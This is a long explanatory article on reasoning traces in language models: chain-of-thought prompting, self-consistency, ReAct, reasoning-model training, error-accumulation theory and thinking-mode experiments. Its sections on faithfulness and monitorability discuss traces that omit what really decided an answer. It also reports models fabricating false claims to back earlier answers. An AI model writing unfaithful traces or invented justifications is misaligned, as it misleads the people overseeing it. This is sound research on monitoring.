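# How written reasoning changes the errors of language models and how they should be evaluated

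## What reasoning traces are and how they are produced

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. For a word problem, it might contain a few calculations, sentences connecting them, and sometimes a false start and a correction. In 2021 and 2022, researchers had to use special training or carefully worded prompts to get models to write traces. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write them without being asked, often at length. Writing a trace prevents many mistakes but introduces others. Evaluators can read, mark and edit the trace and compare it with the answer, as well as check whether the answer is right, but researchers disagree about how much the trace reveals about how the model reached that answer.

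### One token at a time

A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. It takes the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, describe reasoning in these systems as repeated next-token prediction. Nothing in the mechanism changes when the text happens to be an argument. If q is the question and t₁ to t_K are the tokens of the trace followed by the answer, the probability of the whole output is a product:

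P(t₁, …, t_K | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(t_K | q, t₁, …, t_K₋₁)

The answer comes last, so its probability is conditioned on every token of the trace. This conditioning is how a written step can affect what follows, but it doesn't guarantee an effect. A model may give an answer nearly the same probability whatever the trace contains, and the formula still holds.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave an early explanation of why writing out reasoning should help. Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, so the model cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it produces a token. A longer trace allows more runs, and it also stores intermediate results that later runs can use. Nye and colleagues also hoped that committing each result to a definite token would stop small inaccuracies from building up. However, a wrong result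 is also committed to a definite token, and later steps can use it as readily as a correct one.

### The library question

We can illustrate all the methods with one small example. A library has 3 shelves of 24 books each. It lends out 15 books and then receives a donation of twice as many books as it lent. How many books does it have now? The answer is 72 − 15 + 30 = 87.

A model that answers directly writes "87", or some other number, straight after the question, and whatever arithmetic it does has to happen inside the runs that produce that number. A model that writes a trace might produce this:

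> The shelves hold 3 × 24 = 72 books. After lending 15 the library has 57. The donation is twice 15, which is 30. 57 + 30 = 87.

It might also produce this:

> The shelves hold 3 × 24 = 72 books. After lending 15, the library has 57. The donation is twice as many, which is 114. 57 + 114 = 171.

All the sums in this trace are correct, but the model misread the problem and took the donation to be twice the remaining stock. After "114", correct arithmetic leads to 171. A direct answer of 171 would have been just as wrong, but nobody could have located the mistake.

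### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. For long addition, the training text contained the question, then the digit and carry for each column, then the sum, and the models learned to imitate the whole sequence. The method needed a worked procedure for every kind of task. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still distinguishes scratchpads from later methods. It describes a scratchpad as a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, whereas in ordinary written reasoning the intermediate values only appear in sequence.

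Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did without the training. They wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and placed them before the new question. For the library question, the prompt could start with a solved problem about tennis balls, with its steps written out before its answer, and the model would tend to continue in the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write reasoning steps before its answer, whether by examples or by instruction.

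A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and added the instruction "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their procedure calls the model twice. The first call returns a trace. The second call receives the question, the instruction, the trace and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number. The trace is part of the second prompt, so the answer's dependence on earlier text is explicit, and an experimenter could alter the trace between the calls. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the intuition that such prompts split a problem into pieces so small that each is easy to predict.

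A gain in accuracy does not by itself show that the content of the steps caused it. The examples might just activate relevant knowledge, or the extra tokens might help only by adding computation. Wei and colleagues tested both possibilities with one variant that put the worked steps after the answer and another in which the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps. Both did about as well as a prompt with no reasoning, so on those tasks, with 2022 models, the steps had to be in words and come before the answer to help. These results are averages, so they do not show whether any particular trace affected its answer.

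### Voting over several traces

Models usually select tokens with an element of chance, so the same question can yield different traces. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. Self-consistency prompts the model for a trace and an answer, repeats the sampling m times, and returns the most common final answer:

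answer = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

In this formula, aᵢ is the answer in sample i, the term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all m samples. Suppose seven samples of the library question end in 87, 171, 87, 102, 87, 171 and 87, where the 102 comes from adding 72 + 30 and forgetting the loan. The vote returns 87, which has four votes, compared with two for 171 and one for 102.

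Wang and colleagues treat each trace as a hidden variable that serves only to reach an answer, so the vote sums over the traces and counts only the final answers. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even different ones, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. This is plausible when the errors are scattered slips, but much less so when a sentence is easy to misread in one particular way. If the word "twice" leads most samples to 171, the vote returns 171. The method also needs answers that a program can compare for equality, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays.

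### Reasoning that alternates with actions

Sampling a model more times cannot supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the question. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by letting a model mix reasoning with actions. An agent has a set of actions A that affect an outside environment, and ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An item from L, called a thought, is added to the context for the next choice but does not affect the environment. After an action from A, the environment returns an observation. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer.

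Suppose the library question omits the number of loans and mentions only that the lending desk recorded it. The model writes that it needs the desk's figure and issues a search. The observation it gets back is that 15 books were lent. The model then writes that the donation must be 30 and that 72 − 15 + 30 = 87, and answers 87. The whole record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results on one task is called its trajectory. A reader can now check the source of the figure 15. The model can also fail in new ways. A search can return nothing useful, and Yao and colleagues observed that a model can get stuck repeating the same thought and action.

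### Models trained to reason

All the methods since the scratchpad had used the prompt to request reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long trace before it answers. Such models are called reasoning models. Many systems also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the trace on or off in the same model.

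OpenAI disclosed little about the training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, disclosed a good deal more. For a preliminary model, R1-Zero, the developers wrote a template asking for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. They then sampled 16 outputs per question and rewarded each for two things, a correct final answer and the proper use of the tags. The training algorithm compares each output with its group:

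Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive Aᵢ more probable and those with a negative Aᵢ less probable. If all 16 outputs on the library question use the tags and 12 of them end in 87, those 12 each get an Aᵢ of about +0.58 and the other four each get about −1.73.

This reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. For example, a trace might omit the loan, give the donation as 15 books, and conclude that 72 + 15 = 87. The answer is right because lending 15 books and receiving 30 also leaves the library with 15 more, so the trace earns the same reward as a sound derivation. This does not mean that such training favours bad reasoning, since unsound shortcuts will mostly give wrong answers over many questions, but any pressure towards sound steps is indirect.

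R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the final R1 model, the developers therefore added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. In a later stage of training, they also evaluated the whole output, including the reasoning, for harmful content. For o1, by contrast, OpenAI argued that developers must not train compliance with policy or user preferences into a trace if people are to monitor it. A trace therefore reflects what its developers rewarded, which differs between models.

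### What a score records

Researchers usually evaluate all these methods by final-answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning in the trace. This measure is easy to compute, and for many purposes it is the quantity that matters. Each library trace scores 1 if its answer is 87 and 0 otherwise. The sound derivation and the lucky 72 + 15 therefore get the same score, and the trace that misreads the donation scores 0, just as an incoherent one would.

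Wei and colleagues read reasoning traces that LaMDA 137B, an older Google model, produced on school mathematics problems. Of 50 traces with right answers, two had reached them by coincidence. Of 50 with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct apart from minor errors such as a calculation slip or a missing step, while the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. These proportions should not be assumed to hold for current models, but the two kinds of failure need different repairs, and a calculator would help with only some of the minor errors.

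### Four questions about a trace

Evaluators who read the trace as well as the answer still have to decide what to look for in the trace. They might care about at least four properties, which discussions of "good reasoning" often treat as one.

A step is valid if it is true and follows from what comes before it. A grader can check this using the question, the trace and some arithmetic, without access to the model.

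A load-bearing trace is one where changing the content can change the answer. Testing for this requires altering the trace, for instance by replacing 30 with 40, and checking whether the model's final answer becomes 97, because reading the trace alone can't show whether it affects the answer.

A trace is faithful if the factors given in it are the ones that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires independent knowledge of those factors. Wei and colleagues cautioned that a trace suggests how a model might have reached an answer, and that how to fully describe the underlying computation remained an open question.

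Monitorability is how well a particular reader of the trace can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour. Evaluators test it by comparing the reader's predictions with what the model did.

Some invented cases using the library question show how much these properties can differ. Monitorability here means how well a reader can tell from the trace whether anything besides the question itself decided the answer.

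| Case | Valid steps? | Load-bearing? | Faithful? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes the donation as twice the remaining stock, writes this down, and reaches 171 from it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model has memorised the exercise and would answer 87 regardless, but writes out correct working | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model has memorised the exercise, and the trace states only that this is a familiar problem whose answer is 87 | No derivation to mark | No | Yes | Yes |
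| A note in the prompt gives 87 and thereby settles how the model reads "twice"; the trace works through the sum and never mentions the note | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for a reader who knows the model's habits |
| The model works the problem out correctly in a private shorthand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A reader can sometimes detect the note even though the trace does not report it. Suppose that this model normally compares both readings of the donation and skips the comparison only when something else has settled the matter. A reader who has seen many of its traces can then infer from the missing comparison that a note was present. The trace of the memorised exercise, which shows correct working, fails only for the property chosen here and would serve well for predicting the final answer. Calling a model "monitorable" therefore means little without naming the property to be predicted.

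The table also shows why one test cannot replace another. A grader who marks every step of the memorised exercise as correct still doesn't know whether the model used those steps. An experimenter who changes 30 to 40 and gets 97 has shown that the answer depends on the trace, but may still have missed the note that determined how the model read the question.

### Raw traces and summaries

All four questions concern the raw trace, the text the model generated, which users of many commercial systems never see. When OpenAI launched o1, it hid the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It said monitoring would be valuable if the trace was "faithful and legible", which it assumed without demonstrating. Anthropic has also moved to summaries. According to AWS's documentation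 page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's own documentation states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought", and that many models return no thinking text by default. Google offers summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts, and notes that the limits a developer sets on thinking apply to the raw thoughts.

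Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* explains that customers pay for the full thinking tokens, not the summary tokens, so the number of tokens billed will not match the number a customer can count.

A summary can change the answer to any of the four questions. Suppose that a raw trace on the library question first arrives at 171, then goes back to the word "twice", and ends at 87. A summary might give only 72 − 15 + 30 = 87. A grader would find every step valid and would not learn that the model had nearly misread the question. Editing the summary afterwards would not show whether the answer depended on the original trace, since the model did not have the summary as input when it produced 87. If the summary does not mention a note in the prompt, the note may have been missing from the trace or dropped in the summarising. Outside researchers can avoid this problem by using models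 such as DeepSeek-R1, which is publicly available and writes its reasoning in plain view between tags. For a closed system, usually only the developer and anyone the developer shares it with can see the raw trace.

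## Theory: what written steps make possible and how errors accumulate

Since 2023, several groups have proved versions of Nye and colleagues' informal claim that harder problems need more written tokens. The proofs concern idealised models that never make mistakes, for which a longer trace can only help. Real models do make mistakes, and each additional step adds another opportunity for one.

### Why one run of the model is not enough

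A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text in layers. Each layer handles every position in the text at the same time, but it needs the output of the layer below. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of operations that each depend on the one before can therefore be only about 60 layers long. A longer question adds work that the model does in parallel, but the limit on the chain stays the same.

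Each token a model writes lengthens the sequence of steps it can compute. In a 60-layer model, the last layer produces the token, the token enters the first layer on the next run, and any result it holds can pass through all 60 layers again. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the trace. The token must hold a result for this to help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use their theory to explain why the rows of dots in Wei and colleagues' test did not help. A dot is the same symbol whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer.

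Whether the extra depth matters depends on the task. The terms of 72 − 15 + 30 give the same total in any order, and a network can add many such terms in parallel. Tracking five cups as they are rearranged in a row is harder because the order of the moves matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups and then moving the last to the front gives EBACD, while the same two moves in the opposite order give AEBCD. A solver can merge neighbouring moves in pairs and repeat, reducing 1,000 moves to one in about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, and nobody knows how to keep it fixed without an enormous network.

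Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task. Without a trace, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. With a trace that listed the arrangement after each move, the models could solve the task. To test whether the trace helped only by providing more information in training, Li and colleagues ran another condition, in which the models had to predict the same intermediate arrangements but could not write them down and read them back. These models still failed. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, even shallow models did well in this condition at moderate lengths.

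### The theorems and their assumptions

Feng and colleagues studied two school tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime so that they stay small. They proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its width grows only polynomially with the problem size, it cannot give the answer directly once the problem is large enough. But a transformer of constant size can solve both tasks if it writes out its steps. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations.

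The negative half of this result assumes that the class NC¹ contains problems outside the class TC⁰, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that include a majority vote over many inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof also assumes that the model stores each internal number with limited precision, as real models do.

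*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a trace adds depends on how its length grows with the number of input tokens, n.

| Steps before the answer | What becomes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot follow every process with a finite number of states |
| About log n | At most problems solvable in logarithmic memory | No known reasoning problem that benefits |
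| About n | Every process with a finite number of states | The five cups |
| About n² | Searching a network of one-way links | Whether a series of flights joins two cities |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Solving linear equations |

The positive results come from building a transformer that simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, with each token it writes. The construction needs a somewhat unusual transformer, in which attention spreads evenly over the positions it selects, each position can attend to earlier positions but not itself, and the model normalises chosen parts of its internal state separately. The upper limits hold without these features.

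Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different construction, in which each written token is the output of one logic gate, so T tokens can reproduce any circuit of T gates. They also explain why a very short trace adds so little. If each token is one of two symbols, a trace of log₂ n tokens can take only n forms, and a network can work through all of them in parallel. However, their construction allows different weights for each input length, whereas a real model has to use the same weights for all lengths.

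Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a fixed number of steps cannot support search, because the model has to choose its next step based on what it has found and stop when it has found enough. Scores on a test that cuts off every trace at the same short length may therefore depend more on the token limit than on the model's ability.

### What a model could compute and what it learns

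Each of the positive theorems shows that some setting of the weights solves the task, but not that training will find that setting. Feng and colleagues trained models on worked solutions, and these models learned the tasks, while models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. But *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that Feng and colleagues' arithmetic models generalised only from 15 operands to 18. This suggests that the models had not fully learned the procedure, which also works for longer problems.

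The negative theorems apply to trained models, but they limit them less than it may seem. They concern whether a model can solve every case above some unspecified size, so a model with many layers could still be right on all the short cases and most of the longer ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether depth is the main reason that traces help. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) object that the depth account leaves out the model's uncertainty about which task it faces. In their analysis, worked examples help mainly by making the route to the answer less ambiguous and by dividing the problem into sub-tasks that the model mastered in pretraining. The two accounts are compatible, and they probably apply to different problems. The library question needs only four small operations, so a model with dozens of layers should have enough depth for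 it, and Jiao and colleagues' explanation seems more plausible there. Depth matters far more for tracking 500 moves of the cups.

In the constructions of Feng and of Li, the answer depends on the trace, because each run reads earlier tokens to compute the next one. A trained model that reliably solves a problem too deep for one run must also be using its trace, but it may not be using it on an easy question. The theory does not require the trace to be readable. Feng and colleagues' models write ordinary mathematics, but a list of gate values would work just as well.

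### One error rate for every step

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e. The first step is right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e)², and all n with probability

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 0.90. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular form of the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long outputs.

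The same formula also supports a more optimistic reading. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to a desired success rate s and solving for n gives

n = ln s / ln(1 − e)

With a 1% error rate per step, a model has about a one-half chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With a 0.1% error rate, it has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks trivial on a one-step benchmark, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

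At a 1% error rate per token, the formula gives a 1,000-token trace about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being free of errors. Reasoning models regularly solve problems with longer traces than that, so either the error rate is far below 1% or some of the formula's assumptions fail.

The assumption that models never correct themselves is the easiest to reject, because a model can return to an earlier step and fix it. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability r at each later step. Over a long trace, its chance of being on the right track settles at r / (r + e), which is about 91% when e = 0.01 and r = 0.1. The formula without recovery also understates final-answer accuracy when mistakes cancel out, as they did in 72 + 15 = 87, because it gives the chance that every step is right.

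The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few traces, it underestimates how often a trace succeeds. Suppose nine traces in ten contain no errors, and the tenth has ten errors in its 100 steps. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the traces have no errors, instead of the 37% that the formula predicts. When errors cluster, a trace with one mistake is also likely to have others.

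### Do errors concentrate at a few tokens?

Arbuzov and colleagues reject the remaining assumption, that all tokens carry the same risk. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, and a remainder that grammar and context largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They suppose that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates, so reliability depends almost entirely on how k grows with n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k grows with the square root of n, reliability falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k levels off, reliability eventually stops falling.

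Concentrating the risk of error in a few key tokens does not by itself make a text more likely to be error-free. If 10 of 100 tokens are key tokens with a 10% error rate and the other 90 are never wrong, the average error rate is 1% and the chance of no error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is slightly lower than the 0.37 for a text in which every token has a 1% error rate. The concentration helps only if the text gets longer without adding key tokens. At 200 tokens, the chance of no error falls to 0.13 if every token has a 1% error rate, but stays at 0.35 if there are still only 10 key tokens.

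The argument therefore depends on how fast k grows, and there is little evidence about that. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stayed constant, k would grow in proportion to n, and the decay would again be exponential, though slower. Their case for slower growth in k relies on a hypothesis and on indirect evidence, such as a method that compresses 99% of a model's context with little loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their account seems more convincing for an essay, where a few choices determine most of what follows, than for a long calculation, where every addition is a key step.

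### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave an early demonstration that one mistake can produce others. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards, so they had to determine the answer in a single run. The theory implies that a single run is not enough for large versions of the prime and flight problems. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

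GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as its reason. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when Zhang and colleagues presented them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models had apparently produced these claims to fit the answers they had already given, even though they could recognise them as false. These rates are not conclusive by themselves, since a model that tends to answer "no" to any checking question would also score well.

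Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed all errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. However, snowballing persisted in the remaining errors. For GPT-4, about 95% of them contained a false claim that the model could identify as false in a separate context. In one trace, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then invented the third.

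Sinha and colleagues went further by controlling the errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of its common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and the facts, so the model only had to look up each number and add it. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that previous total was wrong.

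Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without a reasoning trace, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that, far higher than the first turn suggests, so the error rate was rising as the task went on.

A rising error rate could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were right, so length contributes to the errors. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but even these models did worse when the history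 contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors. This is direct evidence that errors are not independent, and it is stronger than the snowballing result because the experimenters set the error rate.

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 reasoning models in thinking mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting without reasoning training did not give the same protection, and neither did asking a model to check its answers. Sinha and colleagues consider two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may benefit because the system deletes their traces from previous turns, which lets them approach each turn afresh.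 Removing earlier history also helped models that write no trace, which gives the second explanation some support. Because the errors were in earlier answers, the result does not show that a reasoning model would resist an error in the trace it is currently writing. Experimenters can test this by inserting an error into that trace.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and searched for the largest number of words they could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without a trace, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With one, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models on an artificial task, so the figures are a poor guide to newer systems or to work in which the plan itself may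 be wrong. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a network could in principle do these additions in parallel. The theorems therefore do not rule out a direct answer, and the models without a trace failed because they had not learned to give one.

### The best length for a trace

If smaller steps are easier but every step carries some risk, there should be a best number of steps. Suppose that a problem of difficulty D, split into n equal steps, has an error rate per step of b + a(D/n)². The first term is a risk that no step escapes, and the second shrinks as the steps get smaller. The expected number of errors is then

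nb + aD²/n

which is smallest at n = D√(a/b). With the invented values D = 10, a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, the chance of an error-free trace is 90% for 10 steps, 94% for 32, 90% for 100 and 74% for 300. A harder problem calls for a longer trace, and a model that copes better with large steps (a smaller a) needs a shorter one.

Theories from 2026 explain why accuracy can rise and then fall as reasoning gets longer. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern to errors that accumulate at a rate set by the difficulty of the sub-tasks, and they find that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a path through a tree. In this theory, extended reasoning does harm if the tree has few branches at each point. Above a threshold number of branches, there is a single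 best depth, and reasoning past it increases the error. The paper includes supporting experiments but does not claim that they prove such an optimum for large language models. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many experiments find this rise and fall in accuracy.

But a best length may not exist. *SmartThinker* (2026) compares the lengths of a model's correct outputs with the lengths of all its outputs. A finite best length exists when the correct outputs vary less in length than all outputs do. If both vary equally, accuracy keeps rising with length when the correct outputs are longer on average, and keeps falling when they are shorter. These conditions describe which lengths tend to accompany correct answers, so forcing a trace to the best length might not improve accuracy.

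*The Deterministic Horizon* also disputes the cause of the decline, which it attributes to the model's limited capacity for attention, not the difficulty of the sub-tasks. Dividing the sub-tasks further should help, up to a point, if their difficulty is the cause. But if attention is the cause, dividing them also adds text for the model to attend to, so it may be better to hand the work to a tool.

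## Experiments that turn the trace on, off or make it longer

Theory predicts that a trace should help most on problems with long chains of dependent steps, and that a trace can become too long. Researchers can test both predictions by having a model answer the same questions with and without a trace, or with traces of different lengths, and comparing the answers.

### Two models or two modes

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one does not show how much the trace contributes to the difference in their errors, because the two models usually differ in training too. Training alone can change how often a model hallucinates, that is, makes plausible but false statements. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes conflicting results on this effect. One group found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while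 either stage alone tends to increase it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised training.

Turning a model's thinking mode on and off comes closer to isolating the effect of the trace, because the weights stay the same. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes of Qwen3, a family of models with public weights, in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. An empty pair of thinking tags in the prompt turns thinking off, so the model goes straight to its answer.

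Even this comparison is imperfect. Wang and colleagues used the developer's recommended sampling settings, which differ slightly between the modes. A model may also have learned in training to behave differently in each mode, so its answer with thinking off is not necessarily the one it was most likely to give when it began a trace. Turning thinking off also does not stop a model from reasoning in its answer. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), large models given bare questions, with no request for reasoning, still wrote a median of 197 tokens.

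### Where a trace raises accuracy

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) combined results from over 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning gave large gains on mathematics and formal logic, and much smaller ones on other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps, which a dedicated solver did better than the language model.

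Most of these models reasoned because a prompt asked them to. Models trained to reason show a similar contrast between working something out and remembering it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trace raised Qwen3's accuracy from 37.0% to 55.8% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and from 25.0% to 58.3% on problems from the 2025 AIME (a school mathematics competition). Wang's group measured far smaller gains on factual questions for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with 4.2 percentage points on TriviaQA (a general-knowledge quiz), 1.6 on PopQA and 0.9 on SimpleQA. A model can use a trace to derive a number from the premises of a problem, but not to derive a fact it never learned, so on factual questions the trace can at best help it recall something it half remembers.

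In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), written reasoning lowered models' accuracy on three kinds of task: judging whether a string of letters fits an unstated grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. All three come from psychology experiments in which deliberation makes people perform worse. The largest drop, 36.3 points, came from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, so differences in training may explain part of it. But accuracy also fell when the same model was prompted to reason, which is better evidence that the trace itself causes errors. The parallel with people is imperfect, since the models did not get worse on other tasks where deliberation harms human performance.

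### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

A gain of 4.2 points on TriviaQA could mean that the trace corrected 4.2% of the answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected many more and spoiled some that were right. To find out which, Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by whether the model was right or wrong in each mode. The first four columns of figures below are percentages of all questions, and the last two are ratios calculated from them.

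| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Wrong in both modes | Wrong without trace, right with it | Right without trace, wrong with it | Right in both modes | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 62.98 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 19.32 | 22% | 16% |
| 4 billion | 48.06 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 33.96 | 15% | 20% |
| 8 billion | 36.08 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 44.68 | 14% | 25% |
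| 14 billion | 30.43 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 52.36 | 11% | 26% |
| 32 billion | 28.60 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 54.92 | 10% | 26% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer went from wrong to right on 11.74% of questions and from right to wrong on 7.50%. This produced the 4.2-point gain, but nearly a fifth of all answers changed between right and wrong. Larger models lost a smaller share of their right answers and corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. The raw percentage of answers that changed hides this trend because larger models have more right answers to lose.

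In one example, without a trace, the model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues call such cases thinking-induced hallucination and note that the traces in these cases often contain phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". These phrases would be stronger evidence of thinking-induced hallucination if they were rarer in traces that end in correct answers.

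The losses may be partly or even largely due to chance, although their name implies that thinking caused them. A model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same question in the same mode. Suppose the trace had no effect, and the model had an even chance of being right on 30% of the questions and always gave the same answer on the rest. Between two runs, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% of all answers would change from right to wrong, the same as the figure for the 8-billion model, and another 7.5% would change from wrong to right. Because chance alone would produce as many corrections as losses, the excess of corrections is good evidence that thinking helps on average. Running one mode twice would show how many losses to expect by chance, and many reruns would also show whether the errors are consistent or vary from sample to sample.

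Two of Wang's other results bear on this but don't settle it. The group trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model should think. For the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, following the classifier gave 54.9% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for always thinking. If thinking reliably spoiled answers to a recognisable kind of question, the classifier should have done better, so the losses seem to depend on chance or on the particular trace. The group also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that compares thinking answers with direct answers to the same question. This reduced the number of overturned answers on three tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data hardly changed it. The result suggests a harmful tendency that training can correct, but a model that had merely become more consistent would also overturn fewer answers.

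### Fewer errors of one kind, more of another

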